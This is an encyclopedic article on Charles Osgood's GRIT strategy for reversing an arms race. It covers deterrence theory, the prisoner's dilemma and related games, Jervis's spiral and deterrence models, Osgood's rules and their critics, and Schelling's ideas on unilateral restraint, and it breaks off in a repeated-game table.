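# Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT): Osgood's alternative to deterrence and its tests

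## Deterrence, the prisoner's dilemma and the arms race

Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for reversing an arms race without waiting for a treaty. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed it between 1959 and 1962. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it, and invites the other side to respond in kind. If the other side does, larger steps follow. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a related strategy, gradualism, which begins with symbolic gestures and moves on to negotiated arms reductions. He found support for it in President Kennedy's dealings with the Soviet Union in 1963.

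Osgood proposed GRIT as an alternative to nuclear deterrence, the policy both superpowers then relied on. Deterrence had a serious body of theory behind it, some of which counts against making concessions first.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The practice is much older than the atomic bomb. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gave the skunk and the policeman on his beat as examples in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He thought the consequences of failure had changed. For congressional hearings in 1959, analysts had estimated that a hypothetical attack on the United States with 263 nuclear bombs would kill 50 million people.

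Many people in the late 1950s believed that this prospect made peace nearly automatic, since no sane government would start such a war. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a country can deter an attack only with the weapons it would still have after an enemy struck first. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate bases, the chance of any one of them surviving would be about one in a million.

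Strategists used the term "second-strike force" for one that could survive an attack and still retaliate. A force that an enemy could destroy on the ground was useful only if it fired first. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. The need to survive an attack explains the interest around 1960 in concrete shelters, mobile weapons and the Polaris submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find.

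This reasoning gave even a government that did not want to attack anyone a reason to keep building weapons. An enemy could raise any of the six hurdles, so an adequate force might become inadequate within a few years. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, remarked in the Daedalus issue that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself". Each would soon develop any new weapon the other had, so an advance by one side soon became a threat to it. A commentary on Wohlstetter's argument, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, held that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

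A force large enough to retaliate under any circumstances may also be large enough to attack. Wohlstetter acknowledged a version of this problem in a follow-up piece in Air & Space Forces Magazine, writing that the ability to blunt a badly executed enemy attack might suggest an intent to strike first, unless a very strong second-strike capability went with it. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Brennan quoted, warned that too great a capacity to surprise the enemy "may induce him to strike first". Brennan concluded that after fifteen years of building, both countries were less safe. In 1946 no nation could do serious damage to the United States, and the Soviet Union had little to fear from American bombs; by 1960 each could kill tens of millions of the other's people.

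Negotiated limits came later. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the development from the secure second strike to "mutually assured destruction", the doctrine that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. Treaties on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and long-range warheads followed. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

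Around 1960 the experts disagreed about whether one side could safely make the first cut. Rovere's view implied that the United States could scrap hundreds of bombers as a gesture without losing anything that mattered, while Wohlstetter's implied that a cut in the wrong place could tempt an attacker. The same division appeared in the Daedalus issue. Wiesner doubted that the Western allies could safely halt the arms race by unilateral action. Brennan thought that advocates of partial, graduated unilateral disarmament could make "a strong case" that economic and political pressure would lead others to follow, though he admitted that many of his colleagues would not count such measures as arms control.

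### The prisoner's dilemma

The arms race also has a simple mathematical model, the prisoner's dilemma. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker made up the story that gave the game its name to explain it to psychologists at Stanford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can shorten his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does.

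Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In an arms race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means building weapons. The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where higher is better and each cell lists side A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A therefore does better to defect in either case, and the same holds for B. Both defect and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

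Mutual defection is an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5. On this account, two governments can both understand that the arms race is wasteful and still each be right to stay in it, given what the other is doing.

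Officials reasoned this way long before anyone had described the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Whichever country built alone would gain an advantage over the other. If both Britain and Russia built, they would waste a good deal of money, but Britain would not fall behind. The memorandum favoured building the railway and did not mention the case in which neither country built.

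When the same players expect to meet again, a move can reward or punish what the other did before, so defection no longer wins automatically. The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 once and then 1 nine times, 14 in all, while a player who always cooperates gets 30. But the players must not know which round will be the last, because nobody can punish a defection there, and the temptation to defect then spreads back round by round to the start.

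If both sides in an arms race already under way play tit-for-tat, each keeps copying the other's defection and the race never ends. To end it, one side has to cooperate while the other is still building, and accept the payoff of 0 for at least one round. Osgood's unilateral initiatives are moves of this sort.

### Threats and commitment

Deterrence theory covered more than the prisoner's dilemma. It dealt mainly with how to make threats believable and what happens when they fail. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not bring back the dead and could make matters worse for the retaliator, so an enemy might reasonably doubt that it would happen. In the summary that Brennan quoted, Schelling said that a threat has to be credible, that it may become less credible the more that carrying it out would hurt the threatener, and that the threatener therefore has to commit to carrying it out. He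 also said that a threat works only if the other side can expect to be spared when it complies.

A different game, Chicken, comes closer to this. The payoffs are the same as before, except that mutual defection gives each side 0 and the side that cooperates alone gets 1. Mutual defection is therefore the worst outcome for both, as nuclear war would be. If A is certain that B will defect, A does better to back down and take the 1. This gives each side a reason to convince the other that it cannot or will not retreat. Jervis lists tactics for doing this, including committing oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the situation.

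The best reason to distrust a strategy like GRIT comes from Chicken, where a conciliatory step looks worse than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that makes concessions may lead its rival to expect it to swerve. Jervis also noted that if the rival concludes that the state has little choice but to cooperate, the rival can threaten to stop cooperating unless it receives more.

### The security dilemma

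In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would like to exploit the other, but states may arm against each other even without that wish. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Jervis observed that a householder who puts bars on his windows alarms only burglars, but states have few such harmless measures. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

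Here the stag hunt, a game that takes its name from Rousseau, fits better. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the payoffs above gives this game, in which mutual cooperation is everyone's first choice. There are now two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit, even though he would prefer a share of the stag.

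Governments that overlook the dilemma tend to make it worse. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation which thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". The next year, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, he saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting Chinese hostility, as Jervis (1988) recounts in *War and Misperception*. Jervis found the same mistake in the argument that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions, since the worst that could happen was some wasted money. This argument ignores the possibility that the weapons will frighten the other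 side into arming.

In his earlier article Jervis also set out what makes cooperation easier. A state that can withstand being cheated does not have to defect out of fear, and can wait to see what the other side does. Mutual deterrence can put both sides in that position, so a secure second-strike force might give each side the confidence to stop building weapons, even though it had also been a reason to build them. Inspection helps by giving warning of cheating. Splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, an idea he took from Schelling, also helps, because at each stage either side can see whether the other has kept its part, and loses little if it has not.

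### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Whether a concession calms a rival or encourages it depends on why the rival is arming. Jervis contrasted two explanations in a 1976 book, and they have since been called the deterrence model and the spiral model. In the deterrence model the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, while in the spiral model it is arming out of fear, and each threat meant to restrain it frightens it further.

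The spiral model and the deterrence model both trace wars to misperception. According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a state in a spiral punishes its rival in the false belief that this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival grows more belligerent, the first state decides that the punishment was too mild, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state appeases its rival in the same false belief. The rival makes new demands, and when the state finally sets a limit, the rival doesn't believe it and exceeds it. The spiral model therefore recommends conciliation and the deterrence model recommends standing firm, but either policy is dangerous where the other model applies.

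In his 1988 article, Jervis linked the deterrence model to the Second World War and the spiral model to the First, but warned that neither war fits its model very well. Hitler would have fought even if he had judged his opponents correctly. Britain conciliated Germany in the 1930s partly because it believed German grievances were limited and legitimate. That policy would have been sensible if Germany had been an insecure state, but it was disastrous with Hitler.

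The same course notes describe what makes concessions more or less safe. A rival that knows it is an aggressor will assume that you know it too, and will see any concession as weakness. Giving way to a claim that the rival itself regards as illegitimate sets a wider precedent than giving way to a just one. Strong states are more likely than weak ones to believe that their threats produced the concession. Conceding territory or resources that add to the rival's power may also enable it to take more.

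Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, distinguished the deterrence model from deterrence theory, with which it is often confused. The model adds assumptions that the theory does not need: that the rival is highly expansionist, that the two sides have few interests in common, that the rival knows the defender has no aggressive aims, that it sees concessions as weakness, and that backing down on one issue damages credibility on all the others. One can accept what Schelling and Wohlstetter said about threats and second strikes and still reject most of these assumptions. Glaser also objected that the deterrence and spiral models leave out some kinds of rival, especially the state that is both greedy and insecure. A concession to such a state could ease its fears but also encourage it to demand more.

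It is hard to tell from events which model applies. Growing hostility between two countries may be a spiral, or it may reveal a conflict that was there from the start. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew steadily through the 1930s and ended in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis denied that this was a spiral in the model's sense, because Japan did intend to dominate China and the United States did prefer war to allowing it. Intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. Jervis thought that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it, which favours conciliation on average but doesn't show whether it is the right policy in a particular case.

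He advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong. Such policies combine threats and a visible readiness to fight with reassurance and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He added that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

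## Osgood's strategy and the psychology behind it

Charles Osgood (1916–1991) studied language before he turned to the arms race. After a doctorate at Yale, he spent most of his career at the University of Illinois, where he directed the Institute of Communications Research from 1957 to 1965. Psychologists knew him best for the semantic differential, a technique that measures the feelings a word or idea arouses by asking respondents to place it on scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. His explanation of the Cold War was also based on how people sort the world into good and bad.

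Osgood worked out GRIT over several publications. The earliest, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, and its title suggests that he did not mean to give up the contest with the Soviet Union. In 1960 he published an 82-page report under the strategy's full name, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, and *Cognitive Dynamics in the Conduct of Human Affairs*, on the psychology behind it. The book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962. He noticed the acronym while doodling at a conference, and liked it because it suggested the determination and patience that the strategy would need.

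From 1964 to 1971 Osgood sat on the social science advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He kept revising GRIT's rules. According to Sarah Bidgood, an arms control specialist who has proposed using GRIT between the United States and Russia, his 1980 version put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defected. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), an article for the alumni magazine of Dartmouth, his old college, gives ten rules, with protection first, and his reasons for them. An illness that severely damaged his memory kept him from finishing a planned book on international affairs.

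### The rules

According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood told a Harvard disarmament group that an initiative could be military, cultural, economic or diplomatic, as long as it was peaceful in itself and gave the other side a model for an equivalent act. For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases. It might also make its early warning system work in both directions so that the Soviet Union would be warned of an attack too, which a government planning to strike first would not want to do.

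Osgood modelled the strategy on the arms race. A government that deliberately escalates takes a step without consulting its rival, and the rival answers with a more aggressive one. Technology, logistics and the level of perceived threat limit these steps. Each side hopes to push the other past the risk it can bear before reaching its own limit. GRIT also begins unilaterally and proceeds through limited, reciprocal steps, but each step is meant to reduce tension. In his 1962 book, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted at length, Osgood called this "an arms race in reverse".

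Three of the ten rules of 1983 keep the initiator secure:

- Keep enough nuclear force to inflict unacceptable retaliation after a nuclear attack. Make clear that the force is for retaliation only, and hold no more than deterrence requires.
- Keep enough conventional force to meet conventional aggression at the level at which it occurs. The two sides should stay roughly equal where they confront each other, though both can come down together. Begin in the regions of least tension and move gradually towards the tensest.
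- Scale the risk of each step to the response. If the rival reciprocates adequately, take larger steps. If it does not, continue with steps of about the same risk as before.

Osgood accepted more of deterrence theory than his reputation suggests. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described a new approach to arms control that treated deterrence as central to security policy and tried to improve it. Osgood also kept the retaliatory force, but saw it as a "security base" that allowed a government to take limited risks to reduce tension.

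Another five rules make the initiator's intent believable:

- Signal a complete change of policy at the beginning and keep tight control over everything that might contradict it. Threats and conciliatory promises provoke incompatible reactions, so mixing them destroys the credibility of both.
- Announce each step publicly before taking it, and identify it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
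- Carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has committed itself to anything.
- Continue for a considerable period even if the rival does not reciprocate at all. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding a nail, and admitted that it alarmed most military men.
- Make each step as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible. The early steps carry little risk, so the initiator can choose ones that leave little room for misreading and that wear down resistance to inspection.

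The remaining two rules are meant to encourage the rival to respond. The initiator should vary its steps in kind and place, and should explicitly ask for reciprocation in some form. Osgood listed variety among the security rules because it keeps the initiator from weakening any one region or type of force too much. He also thought that repeated moves in the same place would put pressure on the rival and narrow its options for responding. The request for reciprocation should not specify exactly what the rival must do, because that would make it a demand, which implies a threat of retaliation if the rival refuses.

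In his 1962 book, Osgood also included the rule that the rival should not be able to predict the kind, place or time of a step before it was announced. He left it out of the 1983 list.

Several of GRIT's rules correct faults that Osgood saw in existing policy. In *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), he observed that both superpowers had been making tentative unilateral gestures for years, with little result. Neither government had made them part of a consistent policy, built them up gradually, announced them in advance or spelled out how the other side could reciprocate. Both had used them largely as ammunition in the Cold War. Osgood assumed that if one side kept up a graduated series for long enough, public opinion inside and outside the rival country would force its government to respond, though this was a lot to expect of public opinion in a one-party state.

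### An invented example

The rules limit the risk, as a simplified example shows. Suppose side A has 200 warheads that would survive an attack and needs 100 of them to deter its rival. A begins by withdrawing 5 warheads and doubles the next step each time the rival responds adequately. If the rival never responds, A keeps withdrawing 5 at a time, so it could take 20 steps before it was down to the 100 it needs. A real programme would spread its steps over several fields.

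| Step | Withdrawn if the rival answers | Left | Withdrawn if it never answers | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 195 | 5 | 195 |
| 2 | 10 | 185 | 5 | 190 |
| 3 | 20 | 165 | 5 | 185 |
| 4 | 40 | 125 | 5 | 180 |
| 10 | | | 5 | 150 |

With a cooperative rival, A withdraws 75 warheads in four steps and has 125 left. The doubling must then stop, since a fifth step of 80 would leave only 45. A can withdraw at most 25 more, unless the rival's reductions lower the number A needs. With an unresponsive rival, A has 150 warheads after ten steps and could take ten more steps before reaching its limit.

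Most of the danger lies in two cases that the table leaves out. In the first, a rival answers A's first two steps and then stops. A's third step was 20 warheads, so under Osgood's rule it continues with steps of about that size, and three steps later it has only 105 left. A rival that cooperates briefly can therefore use up A's margin much faster than one that never cooperates.

The rival might also keep building. If its new weapons raised A's requirement by 5 warheads at every step, after ten unanswered steps A would need 150 warheads, exactly the number it would have. A can safely persist only if it can see what the rival is building and can raise its minimum as well as lower it.

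Some later advocates have softened the rule about persisting. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), described the steps as reversible, so that an initiator could undo them without major loss if the rival did not respond. That would protect the initiator better, but a quick reversal would lose the pressure that Osgood expected to build by continuing, and would probably confirm the rival's suspicion that the steps were never sincere.

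### When the rival encroaches

The rules that protect the initiator's forces also determine how it should respond if the rival seizes something during the programme. Osgood wanted conventional forces strong enough for an "appropriately graded" response. If the rival moved troops into a disputed district, for instance, the initiator would resist there with forces on a similar scale rather than abandon the district or escalate to a nuclear threat.

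A would also continue its initiatives elsewhere. In the 1962 version, Osgood said that initiatives should continue regardless of tension-increasing events in other places, and the rule about keeping to the schedule has the same effect. A could therefore fight back in the disputed district and still close a base on another continent on the announced date.

This is hard to reconcile with Osgood's warning against mixing threats and promises. A rival that faces A's troops in one place and receives concessions in another might easily conclude that A is mixing the two as usual. A can best guard against this by keeping its resistance local, limiting it to restoring the previous position, and announcing beforehand that it would defend itself while the programme continued. Osgood's 1983 rules permit all of this, but he did not explain how a frightened government would tell a limited defence from a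 return to the old policy.

### The psychological case

Osgood attributed the arms race largely to what he called the "Neanderthal mentality", habits of thought that he believed all people share. He thought people recognise these habits in others but not in themselves.

Osgood told his Harvard audience in 1961 that every Cold War move produced both a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image" on the other side. Each camp's belligerent steps confirmed the other's picture of it as a bogeyman. Disarmament negotiations seemed futile to him in that atmosphere. But the process could also work in reverse. After a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft and Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had ended, he saw a marked change in how newspaper editorials in both countries portrayed the other. This observation about the press doesn't show that either government's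 intentions had changed.

The mirror images persist because people prefer their beliefs to fit together, a tendency Osgood called "psycho-logic". In experiments, people produced sentences such as "Tom is tall and strong" much more quickly than "Tom is tall but weak", because both qualities in the first feel positive. He thought people judge countries the same way. If we are kind and fair, our enemies must be cruel and unfair, and we judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. Sending troops to a friendly country on an enemy's border looks acceptable when our side does it and outrageous when theirs does.

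People tend to explain away information that doesn't fit this picture. Osgood recalled that in the 1960s many Americans could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a communist trick. They saw both countries as bad, so they expected them to be friends. A concession from an enemy is hard to accept for a similar reason. Bad countries are not supposed to do good things, and the easiest response is to decide that the concession is a trick too. This is the main psychological reason GRIT insists on a long series of steps. A government can dismiss a single gesture as propaganda, but it will find it harder to dismiss a dozen that its rival announced in advance, carried out on time and opened to inspection.

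Osgood held that emotional stress beyond some optimum level strengthens people's most habitual responses relative to less habitual ones, so anxious leaders fall back on familiar policies just when they most need new ones. He cited research on groups making decisions under stress, in which the desire for solidarity led members to consider fewer alternatives and to test their assumptions less. If he was right, deterrence makes it harder to find a way out of the arms race, because it works by keeping both sides afraid. A few small steps that lower the tension might allow leaders to consider larger ones.

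He also thought that immediate and concrete rewards influence people more than remote and symbolic ones. An arms contract brings money now, whereas nuclear war is an abstract possibility that most people would rather not think about. Following this reasoning, Osgood wrote in 1983 that a major nuclear accident with full television coverage might save millions of lives by making the danger real to people.

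The rule against demanding a specific response also has a psychological basis. Osgood believed that a rival's voluntary reciprocation does more to change its attitude than anything the initiator does. A government that freely makes a conciliatory gesture has a reason to see the other side as worth conciliating, whereas one that acts only under threat can attribute its gesture to the threat and keep its old opinion.

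The evidence for this is uneven. It is well established that people link congruent ideas more easily than incongruent ones, but a laboratory task about Tom is weak evidence about the decisions of a government with intelligence services, rival departments and a staff paid to doubt its assumptions. Osgood also remarked that, as a psychologist, he could have predicted people's resistance to his account. That may be so, but a theory is difficult to correct if disagreement with it counts as a symptom. The separate claim that small steps produce reciprocation is easier to test, and psychologists have since tested it in laboratory games.

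### What equilibrium reasoning leaves out

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's preferences are fixed, and the payoff table shows which move serves them best. Osgood held that an arms race partly creates the rivals' preferences and beliefs. Each side's moves change how the other sees it, and therefore what the other will do next. On this account, mutual armament is stable because the rivals fear each other, and arming sustains that fear.

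A payoff table also leaves out how a move is presented. Withdrawing 5 warheads has the same military value whether a government does it silently or announces it as part of a policy, but Osgood expected the two approaches to have quite different effects. This is why so many of his rules deal with announcements, schedules and invitations.

Osgood also objected that critics of GRIT ignored the risk of standing still when they assessed the risks of his proposal. He argued that "remaining frozen in a status quo" at a high level of tension was itself risky in the long run. For example, if deterrence had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 40 years would be about one in three. A programme of small steps could increase the risk slightly at first and still be safer overall if it lowered the annual risk afterwards. Neither Osgood nor his opponents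 could measure these risks.

The strength of his argument depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a stag hunt, changing their beliefs about each other may be enough to end the race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a rival that thinks better of A is still tempted to exploit it, so A needs either a way to punish defection or a change in the rival's preferences.

### Early objections and Osgood's replies

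Osgood expected suspicion abroad and resistance at home, and he met plenty of resistance at home. The most obvious objection was that the rival would accept each concession and give nothing back. He replied that GRIT's risk "comes in small packages". The initiator keeps its ability to retaliate and does not enlarge its steps until the rival responds, so a rival that exploits its concessions gains little. He thought this risk was modest compared with continued escalation against another nuclear power.

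This works better against a crude exploiter than a patient one. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's criticism that nothing in GRIT itself ensures that a rival which has behaved well on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. The rule that scales risk to reciprocation leaves GRIT open to this problem, because a rival can earn larger concessions by making small responses. In the invented example, the exploiter has most to gain from the step of 40 warheads, which comes after three cooperative responses. The minimum of 100 warheads limits the damage, and verification may expose the cheating early, but neither lets A know in advance whether the rival has been sincere.

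Critics also feared that a conciliatory government would look weak. American officials had held this view since the start of the Cold War. Langner and Winter, in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, quote a 1946 memorandum in which Clark Clifford advised President Truman that the Soviets took concessions as signs of weakness and responded with greater demands. The apparent failure of the Munich agreement of 1938 seemed to confirm this. Even a concession that helps prevent a war can look like a defeat. When Soviet ships turned back from Cuba in 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that "the other fellow just blinked", and Khrushchev's concessions in the crisis were one reason for his removal two years later.

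Osgood agreed that a large, sudden concession might suggest a lack of confidence and encourage aggression, so under his rules a country begins with small steps, from a position of obvious strength. It also announces the steps in advance as a policy, to distinguish them from a retreat under pressure, which is how Rusk saw the turning of the ships.

The reply leaves a difficulty, because a rival can misread a concession as a trick or as weakness, and the two call for opposite responses. Continuing the series is right if the rival suspects a trick, since each further step makes that suspicion less plausible, but a rival that sees weakness will take each further unanswered step as more evidence of it. Osgood's psychology dealt mainly with the suspicion of a trick, while Clifford worried about appearing weak.

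Leaders also differ in how readily they make concessions, so a single account of human psychology may not predict how a particular government will respond. Langner and Winter examined government documents from 44 crises, half of which had ended in war. Concessions were more common in documents that showed more concern with friendly relations and less common in those that showed more concern with power. This association does not prove that the motives caused the concessions, though the same researchers found similar results in a laboratory study.

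Allies posed a further problem, because a government that relies on American protection may see an American concession to the Soviet Union as a loss of its own security. Osgood's suggestion of giving up foreign bases would have confirmed that fear. His rules give allies some protection, since they require rough conventional parity where the blocs confront each other and recommend starting where tension is lowest. But the 1962 rule that a rival must not be able to predict a step makes it harder to consult allies beforehand, because consultation risks a leak. West Germany objected bitterly during the initiatives of 1963.

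In the United States, the strategy ran into party politics. Osgood contributed a chapter on reciprocal initiatives to *The Liberal Papers*, a 1962 collection associated with a group of Democratic congressmen. Time's *Throwing the Book* reported that the Republican senator Everett Dirksen said the book's policies, which included demilitarising West Germany and admitting communist China to the United Nations, would amount to "surrender". The Republican national chairman told state officials to make the book a major issue in that year's elections, and congressmen hurried to dissociate themselves from it. Time objected that nearly all the contributors assumed American hostility had caused the Cold War, and quoted Osgood's complaint about the "oversimplified world" of US foreign policy. Osgood applied his psychology to both superpowers, but in an election year opponents could easily present it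 as excusing the Soviet Union.

Osgood told his Harvard audience that the government spent far less on devising initiatives than on paying "experts" to predict that the initiatives would fail. His complaint about research priorities was fair, but it did not show that the predictions were wrong.

In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz admired the advocates of unilateral initiatives but doubted their theory. He thought they had no real evidence that a highly rational policy could be imposed on a highly irrational situation. He argued that officials behave irrationally under stress and that the rewards for behaving rationally were low. Osgood's own account of stress supports this criticism, because if fear makes leaders cling to old habits, a frightened government is unlikely to adopt GRIT or to recognise it in its rival. Horowitz added that many people made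 their living from the Cold War. Workers in arms factories, whom he considered among the most bellicose groups in the country, might fear disarmament more than war.

Osgood argued that change has to come from the top down, through enlightened leaders in positions of influence inside and outside government. In his view, one government with such leaders would be enough to begin GRIT, and its persistence would gradually reduce the stress on the other government. GRIT therefore depends heavily on who holds office.

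### Unilateral disarmament and gradualism

Horowitz distinguished GRIT from unilateral disarmament, though opponents often treated it as unilateral disarmament by instalments. Unilateral disarmament means dismantling a country's armed forces, or at least its nuclear weapons, rapidly and completely whatever the rival does, in the expectation that the rival will follow. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for it in the same issue of Daedalus in which Wiesner and Brennan discussed unilateral measures. The unilateral initiatives in GRIT are much smaller, and never so extensive that the rival can no longer match them. In the invented example, A keeps at least 100 warheads however the rival behaves, whereas a unilateral disarmer would give up all 200.

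Horowitz also described a unilateral system of arms limitation, in which a country sets its own ceilings, publishes its military plans and states what it will do if others take advantage. The country may or may not require anything of its rival. GRIT shares this openness, but its steps are meant to draw a response and gradually reduce tension.

Etzioni's gradualism has more in common with GRIT. Its opening gestures also do not require reciprocity and are meant to establish communication and trust. Negotiations would then freeze the acquisition of weapons and later reduce them, with abolition as the final aim. Etzioni called this a strategy of "maximum gain, minimum regret". The gain may be very large if the rival responds, and the initiator loses only some gestures if it does not.

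GRIT and Etzioni's gradualism differ in their early steps and in the role of negotiations. Etzioni's early gestures were symbolic, so they sacrificed almost no military strength, but a suspicious rival could fairly say that they proved almost nothing. Osgood allowed real reductions from the start, as long as they stayed within the margin of security. These are riskier but give the rival more information. Negotiations are an essential stage of gradualism, whereas GRIT can continue without a treaty. Osgood thought that GRIT might supply the momentum that negotiations lacked, and described it as "more like courtship than marriage", with the two sides sometimes leading and sometimes following.

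Etzioni also expected ideological hostility to fade as the two social systems became more alike. Horowitz thought that all advocates of unilateral initiatives shared this assumption. He objected that the American and Soviet economies had developed differently, that peaceful coexistence might just as well intensify the struggle, and that hostility to the other side had become useful in both countries' domestic politics. This objection weakens gradualism more than GRIT, because Osgood's ten rules don't require capitalism and communism to converge. They depend instead on a rival government that fears war more than it wants to win the arms race and can recognise a conciliatory act.

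## What game theory says about conciliatory first moves

One of the leading game theorists of Osgood's time recommended something similar to GRIT, though Osgood complained that payoff tables leave out how rivals come to see each other. Economists, political scientists and biologists have since built models in which one side cooperates first, and the results support some of Osgood's rules and count against others.

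### Schelling on restraint without a treaty

In his 1960 essay in Daedalus, Thomas Schelling asked whether arms control needed treaties. A government could hold back from some military activity, hint that it would like to keep holding back, and continue for as long as the other side did something comparable. He called this a proposal "embodied in unilateral action".

Schelling's main example was nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing without detailed negotiation or a signed agreement. The Americans had no right of inspection and could not be sure that the Soviets were complying. Schelling thought the moratorium held because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and he pointed out that a signed agreement rests largely on the same expectation. The arrangement was still fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.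 He saw similar restraint in how patrolling bombers kept to their own side of lines that both governments could recognise, and in how neither side jammed the other's military communications.

Schelling did not think reciprocal restraint required trust. Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, and he suspected that the superpowers would see their common interests more clearly if both admitted their distrust. Osgood wanted the initiator's steps to change the rival's attitude, but Schelling's approach needed only a rival that could see its own interest. Schelling also thought restraint should last only while the other side matched it, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to continue even if the rival did not respond for a long time.

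Schelling also considered how a rival would interpret a conciliatory step. A clearly worded treaty can work even if the parties misunderstand each other's motives. Without a treaty, the rival has to infer from the act what the other side wants and what would count as reciprocating. Schelling drew on limited wars, where limits tend to hold if they follow obvious distinctions, such as a border or a ban on nuclear weapons of every size. He therefore expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a selective one in which each side chose its own yields and altitudes.

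This supports Osgood's rule that steps should be unambiguous, but it fits badly with his advice to vary their kind and place, and worse with the 1962 rule that the rival should not be able to predict the steps. A government that closes a base one month and relaxes trade the next may not seem to be following a single policy.

Schelling thought a country could show restraint without having fewer weapons. Suppose the United States built more missile submarines because they could survive an attack and so would not need to fire early in a crisis. This might make the Soviet Union safer, but the Soviets might notice only the additional missiles. Knowing how many missiles the other side had could matter more than the number itself. If each side felt secure as long as the other had no more than twice as many missiles, and each knew the other's total, both could stop at a modest level. A side that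 had to guess would build against the highest number it thought possible. Revealing its own total might therefore be a useful initiative for either side, though it could also help the enemy find targets.

He thought it was worth trying, though he was unsure whether the Soviets would take part. He also doubted that the American bureaucracy and Congress could keep to one coherent policy and convey it to a suspicious enemy.

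### One-sided cooperation in a repeated game

We can calculate what a conciliatory first move could achieve in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Two sides in an arms race that copy each other's last move will stay in it until one of them, say A, cooperates and accepts a payoff of 0. The outcome then depends on whether A cooperates again.

| Round | A cooperates once, then copies B | A cooperates twice, then copies B |
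|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cooperates, B defects | A cooperates, B defects |
| 2 | A defects, B cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 3 | A cooperates, B defects | Both cooperate |
| 4 | A defects, B cooperates | Both cooperate |

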